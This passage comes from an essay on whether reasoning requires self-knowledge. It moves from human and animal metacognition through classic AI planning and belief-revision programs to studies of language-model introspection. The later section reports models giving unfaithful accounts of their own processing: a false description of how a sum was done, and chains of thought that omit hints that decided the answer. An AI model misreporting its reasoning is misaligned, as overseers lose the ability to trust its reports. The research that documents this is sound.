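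Another possibility is that people became able to report their confidence because it helps them work together. Shea, Boldt and colleagues (2014), in *Supra-personal cognitive control and metacognition*, distinguish the monitoring that controls processes within one person from a second system that lets people share the results. Dehaene and colleagues mentioned that pairs of people benefit from sharing their confidence, and Frith (2012), in *The role of metacognition in human social interactions*, reports that discussing it can help even if nobody tells them when they are right. On this view, an individual may need only the simpler kind of monitoring, and explicit self-knowledge helps groups.

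Evidence is mixed on whether other apes use one another's judgments in this way. In a study by Cathal O'Madagain and colleagues, chimpanzees and five-year-old children checked again when magnifying lenses gave them conflicting views of the same food, but only the children checked again when a partner disagreed with their choice. However, according to the 2026 talk, chimpanzees changed their choice more often when only their competitor had good evidence than when only they did.

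Reasoning and self-knowledge may also both depend on language, as Bermúdez's view suggests, or on a general capacity such as a larger working memory. A larger working memory could hold more premises at once, and could also hold a thought together with a judgment about it. These explanations are compatible, but they lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | What would support it |
| --- | --- |
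| Mindreading turned on oneself | People who read other minds poorly also misjudge their own, however well they reason, and animals that read minds well show some explicit self-knowledge |
| Sharing confidence | Practice at exchanging confidence with others improves people's judgments of their own certainty but does little for their reasoning alone |
| Dependence on language | People who learn their first language late are also late to reflect on their thoughts and to reason through long problems |
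| General brain capacity | Reasoning and self-monitoring improve together across species that do not differ in language or mindreading |

None of these findings would show that reasoning can occur without self-knowledge, because the two could also develop together if reasoning required self-knowledge. To test whether it does, researchers need to interfere with one and measure the other. Carruthers and Williams suggest asking people to search for information while judging their own confidence in something else. If the search depends on metacognition, judging confidence should disrupt it more than an equally difficult task that is not about their own minds.

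Researchers could test reasoning more directly by deactivating the frontal regions that affect confidence in monkeys, then giving the animals the choice between B and D or the four-cup task. If the monkeys reasoned as well as before but could no longer tell when they were likely to be wrong, their reasoning could not depend on accurate monitoring. If both reasoning and monitoring got worse, researchers would still have to rule out disrupted working memory as the cause.

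## Programs that plan and revise beliefs with and without a model of themselves

Engineers who design a program can list what it stores, whereas researchers have to infer what a monkey represents from its behavior. If a program reasoned well without storing anything about itself, that would show that reasoning well doesn't always require self-knowledge, though brains like ours might still need it.

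### How AlphaZero chooses a move

In 2017 the company DeepMind announced AlphaZero, a program that had taught itself chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. It chooses moves by a version of Monte Carlo tree search. As Hay, Russell and colleagues explain in *Selecting Computations* (2012), this method simulates many possible continuations of a game, originally by playing random moves until the game ends. AlphaZero replaces the random moves with a neural network. Given a position, the network produces a probability for each move and an estimate of the result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Each simulation then works like this:

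1. Starting from the current position, the program follows a line of moves. It prefers moves that have scored well so far, that the network considers likely, or that it has seldom tried.
2. When it reaches a position it has not examined before, the network estimates the result.
3. The program adds this estimate to the running average for every move along the line.

During training it did this 800 times before each move. It usually plays the move it has examined most often.

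Suppose a knight move has an average of 0.3 after 200 simulations. Later simulations find a reply that traps the knight, the average falls to −0.1, and the program plays a pawn move instead. The program has changed its evaluation in response to new information, but it does not represent that it once evaluated the knight move differently.

The positions, moves, probabilities and values that AlphaZero works with are all about the game. Its designers did not decide what the network would learn, but the network receives only the position and a few facts about the game so far, so it has no information about the search in progress. The search keeps one kind of record about itself, the number of times it has tried each move, and uses this to decide what to examine next, which is a very simple kind of self-monitoring. Older programs did even less self-monitoring. According to Hay and colleagues,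 they typically explored moves in a fixed order down to a set depth.

### Knowing where one is

Some programs need information about themselves. A delivery robot needs its location to plan a route, and it may also need its width and remaining charge. Sloman (2008), in *Varieties of Metacognition in Natural and Artificial Systems*, calls this kind of knowledge external self-consciousness, because other individuals could have the same information, and contrasts it with introspection. Nolte, Pomarlan and colleagues (2025), in *How Metacognitive Architectures Remember Their Own Thoughts*, make a similar distinction. They count a system as metacognitive if it uses models of itself to interact with itself, but they exclude models of its body.

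Route planning may not even require a robot to distinguish itself from other robots. A central computer could plan routes for a hundred warehouse robots using a map of their positions. The map wouldn't label any robot as "me", and the routes could be as good as those a robot planned for itself.

### How a program gives up an assumption

AlphaZero revises numbers, but people also revise beliefs that depend on one another. In the 1970s Jon Doyle designed a truth-maintenance system to revise such beliefs. It works alongside a problem solver that draws inferences, and it records which statements support each conclusion. It labels statements that the program currently accepts "in" and all others "out". "Out" does not mean false, because a program may accept neither a statement nor its negation.

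A statement can also depend on another statement being out. This is how the system handles assumptions. For example, it may accept that it is Tuesday as long as it does not accept that the calendar is wrong.

Suppose a program is in the position of the tourist who finds the museum locked. P stands for "It is Tuesday" and Q stands for "The museum is open".

| Statement | What it rests on | At breakfast | At the doors | After revision |
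| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | "The calendar is wrong" being out | in | in | out |
| If P then Q | "The guidebook is wrong" being out | in | in | in |
| Q | P, and "if P then Q" | in | in | out |
| The market is on today | P, and the market's being on Tuesdays | in | in | out |
| Not Q | The locked doors | out | in | in |
| The calendar is wrong | Nothing at first | out | out | in |

At the doors, Q and not Q are both labelled "in", meaning currently believed. The simplest truth maintenance systems, which are justification-based, cannot detect this conflict themselves, so the problem solver has to report it. The course notes *Problem Solving and Truth Maintenance Systems* explain that a justification-based system does not process the meaning of sentences, whereas a logic-based one can relate a statement to its negation.

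The system then traces the recorded support backwards. "Not Q" rests on an observation, while Q rests on two assumptions, P and "if P then Q". The system retracts one of these assumptions, in this case P, treating the calendar as wrong. Q then loses its support, and so does the conclusion that the market is on. The system keeps statements that did not rest on P, such as the hotel's breakfast hours.

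The record shows which assumptions could be wrong, but not which one to give up. The program might choose arbitrarily and try the other if it meets a new conflict, for example when it sees Tuesday's date on a newspaper. Or its designers might rank the assumptions by how often calendars and guidebooks are wrong. Because this ranking is about calendars and guidebooks, the program needs no information about itself beyond its labels and records of support to make the tourist's choice, which Fricke's account left partly unexplained.

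Traditional search programs responded to a contradiction by undoing their most recent choice, even if that choice had nothing to do with the contradiction. A program that records the reasons for its beliefs can instead go straight to the assumptions behind the contradiction. Doyle (1977), in *Truth Maintenance Systems for Problem Solving*, reports that this gives vastly better performance.

### Do the labels represent beliefs?

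Shoemaker thought that recognising such an inconsistency required awareness of one's own beliefs. The program recognises and resolves one, so it is a counterexample to his claim unless its labels count as awareness of its own beliefs.

The label on P describes the program, not the calendar or the museum. It can correctly show that the program accepts P even if it is really Wednesday. Kammerer and Frankish define introspection broadly and allow for artificial counterparts of human beliefs. If a statement the program accepts is such a counterpart, its labels seem to count as introspection, since the program uses them to control what it does.

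But one could also say that the label is part of the program's belief and not a representation of it. Unlike a thermometer reading, which can be wrong about the temperature, the label on P cannot be wrong about whether the program accepts P, because in this program accepting P just means having that label on it. Sloman calls introspection trivial when a program merely checks what is in one of its registers. He says non-trivial introspection requires a subsystem that observes the others and describes their states as representations, in a lasting form that the system can use for many purposes.

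Sloman uses the term "meta-semantic competence" for the ability to represent things that themselves represent other things. In his example, a man believes there are fairies in his garden and wants to keep them happy. To understand him, you have to represent what he believes without believing it yourself. Labels can't do this, because they show only which statements the program itself accepts.

The second answer seems to fit the labels better. After the revision, P is labelled "out", but so is "It is Thursday", which the program never accepted, so the labels do not distinguish a belief the program has given up from one it never had. In this respect the program is like the three-year-olds who found pencils in a sweet box and could not say that they had expected sweets.

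Defenders of Shoemaker could still prefer the first answer. But if a label is enough for awareness of a belief, then even a very simple bookkeeping program has such awareness, and we learn little about people from the requirement.

### Remembering past beliefs

In 1995 John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, proposed that robots should be able to know their own mental states. Nolte and colleagues quote his suggestion that a robot keep "a journal of physical and intellectual events" so that it could refer to what it had previously believed, observed and done.

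One example is a household robot that plans to wash clothes and hang them out to dry because the forecast is sunny. When the forecast changes, the robot needs to find the decisions that depended on the old forecast and leave the rest of its schedule alone. A record of what each decision depends on would be enough for that. But if the robot has told its owner that the weekend will be dry, it needs to know what it said to correct the statement, and what it believed at the time to explain the mistake. It would also need its past predictions to find out that one of its weather services was usually wrong.

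Nolte and colleagues reviewed 36 designs that store such memories of their own processing. Some record sequences of events in symbolic form, while others record something as simple as a level of arousal. The designs use these memories to diagnose errors, repair themselves or set new learning goals. The reviewers found the approach promising but noted that the field has no shared benchmarks, so it is hard to tell how much the memories improve reasoning. They also cite an estimate that only about a third of cognitive architectures, programs meant to imitate human thought in general, have any metacognition. The others can still reason and plan to some extent, although none can do so as well as a person.

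### Reasoning from ignorance

You probably know whether you have an older brother. If you don't have one, you may never have heard anyone say so. You believe it because you would know if you had one, and you know of no such person. In the 1980s the computer scientist Robert Moore (not the G. E. Moore of Moore's paradox) developed autoepistemic logic to describe this kind of reasoning. It adds a symbol, L, for "I believe that". If B means "I have an older brother", the argument is:

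1. If B, then LB. (If I had an older brother, I would believe that I had one.)
2. Not LB. (I don't believe that I have an older brother.)
3. So not B. (I don't have an older brother.)

The argument is valid in ordinary logic. Its second premise is unusual in that it is true simply because B is not among the reasoner's beliefs. To use this premise, a program has to check what it believes and express the result in a form it can combine with other premises.

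Autoepistemic reasoning differs from a guess based on what usually happens, such as assuming that a bird can fly. *On The Relation Between Default and Autoepistemic Logic* (Konolige, 1988) describes autoepistemic logic as being about what must be true if a certain fact is not known. If the reasoner learns that he has a brother, his premise that he knows of no brother stops being true, just as "I am hungry" may stop being true after lunch.

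Moore's logic describes an ideal reasoner. It believes everything that follows from its beliefs, believes that it believes all of this, and believes that it does not believe anything else. This goes beyond the second demand Barnett considered, which is that anyone who believes something should believe that she believes it. Such self-knowledge can have strange results when the reasoner accepts only two premises, "If I don't believe P, then Q" and "If I don't believe Q, then P". It could believe Q because it does not believe P, or believe P because it does not believe Q. Both sets of beliefs are stable, and the premises give no reason to prefer either.

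No real program has the unlimited time and memory that Moore's ideal reasoner would need. *Reasoning Situated in Time I* describes a program that solves the brother problem while keeping track of the passing time. The program can also refer to its own reasoning, which lets it detect and correct a direct contradiction.

A program can sometimes reason from ignorance without representing its ignorance. A railway program may have a rule to answer that there is no 9:15 train if it finds none in its timetable. The rule works because its designers know the timetable is complete. People's knowledge is more uneven. You would know if you had an older brother, but you might not know if you had a second cousin in Australia. To tell these cases apart, a reasoner has to consider what it would know, which is a question about itself. It may not need a special inner sense to answer, since it could search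 its memory as a clerk searches a filing cabinet, but it does need information about its own knowledge.

### Deciding whether to keep thinking

Knowing how well one thinks can also help. Metareasoning is reasoning about which computations are worth doing, and Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed an influential theory of it. In its simplest form, the value of a computation *c* is:

VOC(*c*) = E[max *U*′(*a*)] − max *U*(*a*) − cost(*c*)

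Here *U*(*a*) is the agent's current estimate of how good action *a* is, and *U*′(*a*) is its estimate after the computation. "Max" selects the best action, and E is the average over the computation's possible results. The value of thinking further is therefore the average improvement in the agent's choice, minus a penalty for thinking. According to *Learning to select computations* (2017), the agent should stop and act when no computation has a positive value.

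Hay and colleagues use an example in which an action is equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 1.75, and finding out which lowers the agent's total by 0.2. Suppose the only other action is certain to be worth 0.8. Without checking, the agent should choose the uncertain action, which is worth 1 on average. If it checks first, half the time it will find that the action is worth 1.75 and take it. The other half, it will find 0.25 and take the 0.8 instead. This averages 1.275, a gain of 0.275. Since that is more than the 0.2 lost by checking, the agent should check.

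If the certain action is worth 0.5, checking gains only 0.125, and the agent should act immediately. If it is worth 0.1, checking gains nothing, because the agent will choose the uncertain action whatever it finds. *Rational Metareasoning* (Liu, 1999), which summarizes a chapter by Russell and Wefald, gives the same two reasons not to compute: the delay may outweigh the benefit, or the result may not change the agent's decision.

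Considering only one computation at a time can be a mistake. Hay and colleagues' example also includes a second action that is equally likely to be worth 1.5 or −1.5, and checking it subtracts another 0.2 from the agent's total. Suppose the certain action is worth 0.5. If the agent checks the first action and gets a bad result, it can then check the second. This raises the average value of the bad case from 0.5 to 0.8, after subtracting the 0.2 for the second check. The whole plan is worth 1.075, compared with 1 for acting at once. Hay and colleagues note that agents that look only one computation ahead tend to stop thinking too early.

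The agent in these examples needs to know how far its estimates might be from the truth. An estimate of its own reliability can be enough for this, without a review of its individual beliefs. Suppose a game program's quick choice is wrong in 30% of positions of a certain kind, and a wrong move lowers its score by 0.5 on average. A longer search always finds the right move but carries a time penalty of 0.1. Searching gains 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 before the penalty, which is more than 0.1, so the program should search. In positions where its quick choice is wrong only 10% of the time, searching gains only 0.05, so the program should move immediately. An observer could work out these percentages from the program's past games, so the program does not need introspection to get them.

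*Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* describes an agent that uses incomplete information about its own problem-solving to decide how much effort to spend, and applies this approach to medicine. In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, Russell and Wefald (1989) tested their theory with a program that plays the board game Othello. It soundly beat a program that used alpha-beta, a standard search method, while examining significantly fewer positions. Both programs evaluated positions in the same way, so the difference came from how they chose which positions to examine. Information about the value of its own computations therefore improved the program's play. But alpha-beta programs can play Othello without this information, which fits the view that it is useful but not necessary.

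### Learning when to plan

Programs without metareasoning still have to stop planning at some point. Budd, Lacerda and Hawes (2026), in *Think Fast! Learning to Control Online Reasoning in Stochastic Environments*, say that designers usually fix the planning time in advance, using what they know about the agent and its likely problems. The program then relies on its designer's knowledge of it instead of on self-knowledge.

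Budd and colleagues wanted agents to learn for themselves when to plan. One of their examples is a robot crossing a radioactive area, where it absorbs radiation while it stands still to plan. It does best to plan in a safe place and then cross the dangerous part without stopping. A robot that cannot open doors may save effort by waiting to see whether a door is open before planning a route through it.

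At each step, Budd and colleagues' agent either acts on its current plan or runs its planner for a short fixed time, using settings it chooses. The planner's full internal state is too large for the agent to learn from, so the agent receives a summary, which can include the size of the planner's search tree, the number of samples it has taken and how much its latest calculation changed its estimates. The agent also receives its location and a brief description of the problem. It learns by trial and error which choices give the best long-run results. Budd and colleagues report that it outperformed both fixed and adaptive methods on two families of problems.

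Koriat's work on memory suggests that people use the ease of recalling an answer to decide whether to keep trying. The agent uses its summary in the same way, and it needs no concept of a belief or a plan to do so.

The result also shows how metareasoning can avoid the regress that Kornblith raised against reflection. If every calculation required another to check whether it was worthwhile, a program would never act. Budd and colleagues point out that metareasoning must save more effort than it takes. Once trained, their agent can decide quickly whether to plan, and nothing has to check that decision.

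### Possible kinds of introspection

These programs have very different kinds of information about themselves. Kammerer and Frankish offer a way to compare them by mapping how introspection can vary.

Introspection can be more or less direct. Budd's agent gets its information straight from the planner, but another system might work out its own states from its behaviour, as Shoemaker's George would. The information can also be more or less conceptual, ranging from a number for the size of a search tree to Moore's "I don't believe that I have an older brother", which is conceptual because it can combine with any other premise. Systems also differ in whether they can change how they monitor themselves.

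Artificial systems might track things that people cannot introspect, such as how much energy a thought uses or exactly when they formed a belief. They might also have several separate monitors. Sloman describes a security program by Catriona Kennedy in which monitors watch both the main system and one another, so an intruder has to disable all of them at once. A program could therefore have useful information about itself without anything like human self-knowledge. Kammerer and Frankish add that many possible minds would have no use for introspection.

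Different reasoning tasks require different kinds of information about the reasoner:

| Task | Information about the reasoner |
| --- | --- |
| Choosing a move in a game with known rules | Which side it is playing |
| Moving through a building | Its location and size |
| Resolving a contradiction | What it accepts and what each statement rests on |
| Deciding how long to think | How reliable its estimates are and how quickly they improve |
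| Concluding that something is false because it would know if it were true | What it does not believe, and on which subjects its knowledge is complete |
| Explaining or learning from a past mistake | What it used to believe |

Only the last two clearly involve knowledge of beliefs, and even there a built-in rule can replace that knowledge if the designers know that the program's information is complete.

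### Do narrow successes count as higher cognition?

AlphaZero plans, and a truth-maintenance system helps a program revise its beliefs. But reasoning well means succeeding over a wide range of problems. AlphaZero plays only board games and needs new training for each one. A truth-maintenance system can store statements on any subject, but it relies on the problem solver to draw inferences from them. It can trace the reasons for a conclusion but cannot evaluate whether they are good, so it does not engage in what Burge calls critical reasoning.

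These programs are good evidence that planning and belief revision do not in themselves require knowledge of one's own beliefs. Someone could still argue that a reasoner needs such knowledge when it has to deal with many subjects at once, but they would need to explain why the number of subjects matters.

Sloman offers one reason why a program might need to monitor itself. A system that works in many different situations can use a separate module for each. If every module had to keep checking whether it should hand over to another, the design would be complicated and prone to error. It is simpler to add a module that monitors the others and switches between them. This argument, like Schwitzgebel's about coherence, supports some self-monitoring, but the monitor only needs information about which module suits the situation.

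Uncertainty about the world could be another reason for a program to model itself. Budd and colleagues assume that the planner has an accurate model of its environment, as AlphaZero has of its games. They regard metareasoning without such a model as largely an open problem. An agent that might be wrong about how the world works has more need to know how reliable it is, but it can know this without thinking about its beliefs as beliefs.

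The brother argument is a better reason to expect self-knowledge in a general reasoner. Designers can ensure that a timetable is complete, but nobody can ensure that a general reasoner's knowledge is complete, so it will often have to judge whether it would have heard about something if it were true. It could make some of these judgments with separate rules for family members, trains and so on, but it would also meet subjects its designers had not foreseen.

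Sloman's work also suggests how planning and self-knowledge could occur together even if neither needs the other. To plan, a system has to represent actions it might take without treating them as actions it has taken. Sloman calls this encapsulation and says a similar mechanism could represent what other people believe, or what the system itself used to believe. A mind that evolved encapsulation for planning might therefore have developed self-knowledge more easily. We can look for such a mechanism in a program whose design we know, but large language models learn most of their internal structure in training.

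## What language models can report about their own processing

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. The best models can now solve hard mathematical problems, write working software and carry out plans with many steps. They can also draw and revise conclusions on almost any subject, so they come much closer to reasoning well over a wide range of problems than AlphaZero or a truth-maintenance system does. Unlike those programs, they will explain in fluent English how they reached an answer, and researchers can compare the explanation with what the network did.

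### Explanations that do not match the processing

In 2025 Anthropic traced how one of its language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, answers simple questions. To add 36 and 59, the model used two routes at once. One estimated the rough size of the answer, and the other worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the method children learn at school, which involves carrying, although the routes they had traced did not. *Sabrina Hossenfelder looks at Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2025) quotes its reply: "I added the ones (6+9=15), carried the 1".

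The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder concluded that the model lacks self-awareness, but one sum is too little evidence for that. People also cannot say how their brains produce "15" when they see 6 + 9. However, a person who had not carried a 1 would usually know it. The model got the sum right but gave a false account of its method.

Other researchers have planted hints in questions and read the model's chain of thought, the intermediate text it writes before its final answer. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples in which the right option was always (A). The models tended to choose (A) for new questions, even when it was wrong, and their chains of thought contained arguments for that choice but no mention of the pattern. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tried hints such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the options. When a hint changed the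 model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in about 39%.

Both models are now old, and newer ones may mention the hints more often. The omissions could mean that the models had no information about the hints' influence, or that they had it but had learned not to write about it, much as some people in Grassi's choice blindness experiment noticed the swapped pictures and kept quiet. Either way, the hint studies establish that a model's written reasoning can leave out something that determined its answer.

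### What would count as introspection

Whether models ever have access to their own states depends partly on the definition of introspection, and researchers have proposed several.

In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) give a deliberately lightweight definition of introspection. A self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism of the model, and if a causal process links that state to the report. In one of their two examples, Google's Gemini wrote a poem about elephants and then described its creative process in six steps. The last step included reading the poem aloud several times, which Gemini could not have done. Comșa and Shanahan conclude that it was imitating the way people talk about writing.

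In their second example, Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini whether its sampling temperature was high or low. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses words, and the model has no direct access to this setting. At a low temperature, Gemini wrote that its recent answers had been consistent and focused, and correctly estimated that its temperature was low. At a high temperature, it gave a garbled reply denying that it had a temperature. Comșa and Shanahan count the correct answer as a minimal case of introspection because the temperature affected the text, which in turn led to the report.

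Song, Lederman and colleagues, in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, think this is too generous, since anyone could read Gemini's answers and judge how random they look. On their definition, a system introspects only if it can learn about an internal state more reliably than a third party could by any method that uses the same amount of computation or less. In their own temperature experiments, they found that models could appear to introspect in the lightweight sense while failing this test. Morris and colleagues used much the same standard for people when they asked strangers to work out someone's preferences from the same choices between homes.

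*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four criteria for counting a model's report of its own state as introspective. First, the report must be accurate. Second, it must depend causally on the state it describes. Third, that dependence must run inside the model, not through text the model has already written. Fourth, the model must represent the state as a state before or while reporting it. To explain the fourth criterion, Lindsey imagines stimulating a model so that it tends to write "love", then asking what it is thinking about. The model might begin "I am thinking about" because of the question and finish with "love" because of the stimulation. The sentence would be true, but the model would not have recognised anything about itself.

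Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, reduce the requirements for introspection to two. The first is privileged access, meaning that the model's report must depend on its internal states in a way that nobody could reproduce from the input alone. The second is second-order computation, in which the model represents something about its own representations, for instance that its answer came from a guess. They point out that a model always uses its internal states, even to judge whether a film review is favourable, which nobody would call introspection. They compare the distinction to that between an ordinary computer program, which uses the values in its memory, and a reflective program, which can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them.

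| Definition | What a self-report needs | Does the temperature estimate count? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comșa and Shanahan | Accuracy, and a causal link to the state | Yes |
| Song and colleagues | Greater reliability than any equally cheap method open to others | No, because others can read the same text |
| Lindsey | Accuracy, and an internal causal link that passes through a representation of the state | No, because the model inferred it from its own output |
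| Singh and colleagues | Privileged access and second-order computation | No, because the cue is in the text |

A model that meets only the lightweight definition might still have self-knowledge, since people also sometimes learn what they believe by interpreting their own behaviour. The stricter definitions describe one way of getting self-knowledge, so a model that fails them is not necessarily reasoning without it.

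Zakharova argues in *Missing the Subject* that current models do not introspect. In her view, introspection requires a subject who persists while it happens, and a language model has none because each step of a conversation is a separate processing event, possibly in a different data centre. She also holds that a person who introspects cannot be right about a mental state but wrong about whose it is. Gemini could make that mistake, because the text it judged might have come from another system. Finally, she objects that if introspection required only self-monitoring that guides behaviour, many systems that clearly do not introspect would qualify.

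If Zakharova is right that these models lack a persistent subject, nothing in them has self-knowledge, however well they reason. A critic could use the same premise to deny that they reason, but would also have to argue that reasoning requires a persistent subject. Burge's requirement that a reasoner retain its earlier steps does not establish this, because a model has the earlier text available at every step.

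### Predicting one's own behaviour

One test of privileged access compares how well a model predicts itself with how well another model predicts it. In 2024 Felix Binder and colleagues trained a model to answer questions about what it would do in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model on records of the first one's behaviour. The first model predicted its own behaviour better than the second did, though only on simple tasks. Singh and colleagues note that it might have done so by running through the computation it would perform in the real situation. Similarly, someone who wonders which city she would name if asked can just think of one. She can predict her answer better than other people can, without a theory of herself or any thought about her own thoughts.

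In 2025 Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald tested whether language models have special access to their own knowledge of language. A model assigns a probability to every sentence, so researchers can measure which of two sentences it treats as more likely without asking it. They compared these probabilities with the answers 21 models gave when asked about the sentences. Both methods showed good knowledge of grammar, but the researchers found no evidence that a model's answers matched its own probabilities better than they matched those of a very similar model.

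Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, tested newer models on a wider range of tasks, which they call Introspect-Bench. A model had to do the following without any written reasoning:

- predict a particular word, somewhere from the first to the tenth, in the answer it would give to a prompt;
- predict which option it would choose in an ethical dilemma after reasoning at length;
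- identify which of five wordings of a question had produced a given response;
- write clues to a secret word for a fresh copy of itself to guess.

Models predicted the right word between 38% and 60% of the time. Across the tasks, they generally predicted their own behaviour better than other models did (p = 0.021). But models that did well on one task did not reliably do well on the others, so the tasks may draw on separate skills rather than one general ability to introspect.

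The clue task is also weak evidence of self-knowledge. Two copies of a model make the same associations, so one copy could guess the other's word even if neither represented anything about itself. Another of Naphade's experiments shows how a model can learn to make true statements about itself without inspecting itself. The researchers trained a small model to begin its answers to 500 questions with arbitrary labels. The model then got better at answering "What will my first word likely be?", which was not one of the training questions.

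Singh and colleagues re-examined two studies in which models had to predict labels derived from their own internal states. In one, by Li Ji-An and colleagues, the labels largely followed the meaning of sentences, such as whether someone had acted wrongly. Singh and colleagues then used labels that still corresponded to a direction in the model's internal states but were unrelated to the sentences' meaning. The model's accuracy fell almost to the level it would reach by always giving the more common label.

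In the other study, models predicted how strongly they would hold to a fact they had learned, such as that Paris is the capital of France, when the prompt contradicted it. Gemma 3 chose the correct label out of three 48% of the time in one version of the task and 42% in another. A simple classifier given only the two names, such as "France" and "Rome", scored 57% and 50%. Models could therefore have succeeded at these tasks by attending to the sentences and names they were given.

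### Injected concepts

Lindsey avoided this problem by changing a model's internal state without changing the text. For example, to find the pattern of activity for capital letters, he recorded the model's activity as it processed a prompt in capitals and subtracted its activity for a control prompt. He then told the model that he might inject a "thought", added the pattern to its activity, and asked whether it noticed anything.

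In one trial, Claude Opus 4.1 replied that it noticed an injected thought that seemed related to loudness or shouting. It reported the injection before it had written anything about shouting, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own words. Lindsey emphasises that the models usually fail. Even the best he tested, Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, succeeded only about 20% of the time when he injected the pattern at a suitable place and strength. The models may also invent further details, such as that a thought was "overly intense".

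Another of Lindsey's experiments tested something closer to knowledge of one's own intentions. He inserted the word "bread" into the model's side of a conversation where it made no sense. When he asked about it, the model said the word was an accident. But if he also injected the concept of bread earlier in the conversation, the model said it had meant to write the word. It seems to have used its earlier internal state to decide whether it had intended "bread". The injection also led it to claim a word it had not chosen, much as people in choice blindness experiments defend choosing faces they had actually rejected.

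Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the main experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts. At the most favourable point for injection, Qwen3-235B reported an injected thought in 54% of coherent trials, and Llama 3.1 405B in 32%. Neither model reported one in the control trials without an injection, although there were only 30 of these for Qwen and 50 for Llama. The models rarely named the right concept, with best rates of 14% for Qwen and 13% for Llama. "Apple" made up 75% of Qwen's wrong guesses.

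If the models could sense what the injected thought was about, we would expect their wrong guesses to be related to it. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something unusual has happened and then make up the content, as Nisbett and Wilson thought people do when they explain their behaviour. Two further experiments support this. When the researchers put the injected word into the model's earlier reply, the model became much better at naming the concept but only slightly better at detecting the injection. The model named the concept much less often when they stopped the injection before it began to answer.

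Even detection is uncertain, because injections make models more willing to answer "yes" to strange questions. In one of the settings that worked best, Qwen said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. In many other settings, it was as likely to report an injected thought in another model as in itself. But models may also detect more than they report. In many trials where a model answered "no", its middle layers had favoured "yes" 10 to 1,000 times more strongly than they did without an injection, and later layers suppressed the signal.

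In Lindsey's experiment, the models' internal activity was unusual in exactly the trials where someone had altered it, so the experiment couldn't distinguish detecting the alteration from detecting an unusual state. To separate the two, Singh and colleagues added trials in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often mistook these for injections, even when the instructions explained the difference. This suggests that they respond to anything unusual.

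Sensitivity to unusual states could help a reasoner, but it is much less than knowing what one believes. It resembles the feelings of ease or difficulty that Proust describes, which can guide a person who has no thoughts about her own mind.

### How a change becomes a report

Singh and colleagues point out that a rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever total activity passed a threshold could detect many injections. They think researchers must look inside a model to find out whether it does anything more than this. Several studies in 2026 did so. Uzay Macar and colleagues found that some early components carry evidence of an injection and suppress later components, which would otherwise produce the default answer that there was no injection.

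Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, used a task that is easier to score. They injected a concept at one of ten places in a text, or nowhere, and asked three smaller models to identify where. On average, the models found the right place in 44% to 66% of trials, compared with 10% for guessing. The models failed when the researchers injected a random pattern of the same size, so they were not just detecting the amount of extra activity.

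Zou and colleagues then examined attention heads, the parts of a network that carry information from one place in the text to another. They found a small group of "gate" heads that affect whether the model reports a change at all, and a small group of "router" heads in a later layer that help select the place it names. When they combined gate activity from an injection at one place with router activity from an injection at another, the model usually named the second place. When they reset the gate heads to their normal activity, the models made fewer reports, even though the router heads still carried the location.

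Zou and colleagues argue that detecting an internal change counts as introspection if the report depends on the change through an internal process and is not a direct translation of it. This is reasonable under Lindsey's definition, but a gate and a pointer could also be a narrow mechanism that gives the model no information about its beliefs.

Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) give another reason for caution in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*. They altered a model's processing of one sentence out of nine, then compared the model's own answer about which sentence it was with that of a simple classifier trained to read its internal activity. Early in the model's training, the classifier identified the affected sentence 98% of the time, while the model was right 11% of the time, which is chance. In the finished model, the figures were 99% and 90%. Even untrained networks with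 random weights contained some information about the affected sentence's location.

The finished model may therefore have learned to report a trace that is very easy to read, so its success does not show that it could report on its processing more generally. When the researchers altered the sentence at a slightly later layer, the same model identified the altered sentence only 38% of the time.

### Good choices with poor self-reports

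*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) compares a model's self-reports with the quality of its thinking, which none of the experiments above does. The researchers trained a model to choose on behalf of 100 fictional characters. For instance, it might choose for Gregor Samsa between two washing machines that differ in price, noise and three other attributes. The researchers randomly generated the weight each character gave to each attribute and never told the model these weights, so it had to learn them from examples of the characters' choices. In separate conversations, they asked the model to state the weights.

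Early in training, the model chose well. The weights that best explained its choices correlated at 0.82 with the true weights, but at only 0.25 with the weights the model reported. After more training on choices, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although the researchers had never trained the model to report weights. Smaller models also learned to choose well, but their reports never became accurate, and two models' reports ended up negatively correlated with their own choices.

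The accuracy of a model's reports seems to depend on where the model stores what it has learned. As the reports improved, information about the weights moved to earlier layers, where the processes that produce verbal answers may be able to use it. Atkinson and colleagues then compared 32 pairs of models that chose equally well but differed in how accurately they reported. The accurate models tended to rely on the same internal components for choosing and reporting, while the others relied on largely different components for the two tasks.

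This is a clearer dissociation than any of the cases in people, because the researchers could produce it at will. A system can weigh five considerations correctly without being able to report how it weighs them. However, the weighing is a narrow, heavily practised skill, like an expert's. The question was also about Gregor Samsa's preferences, so the model may have been unable to describe a character it could imitate, which is not quite the same as lacking self-knowledge. And even the early model could presumably have reported which washing machine it had chosen.

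### A shared workspace for reasoning and report

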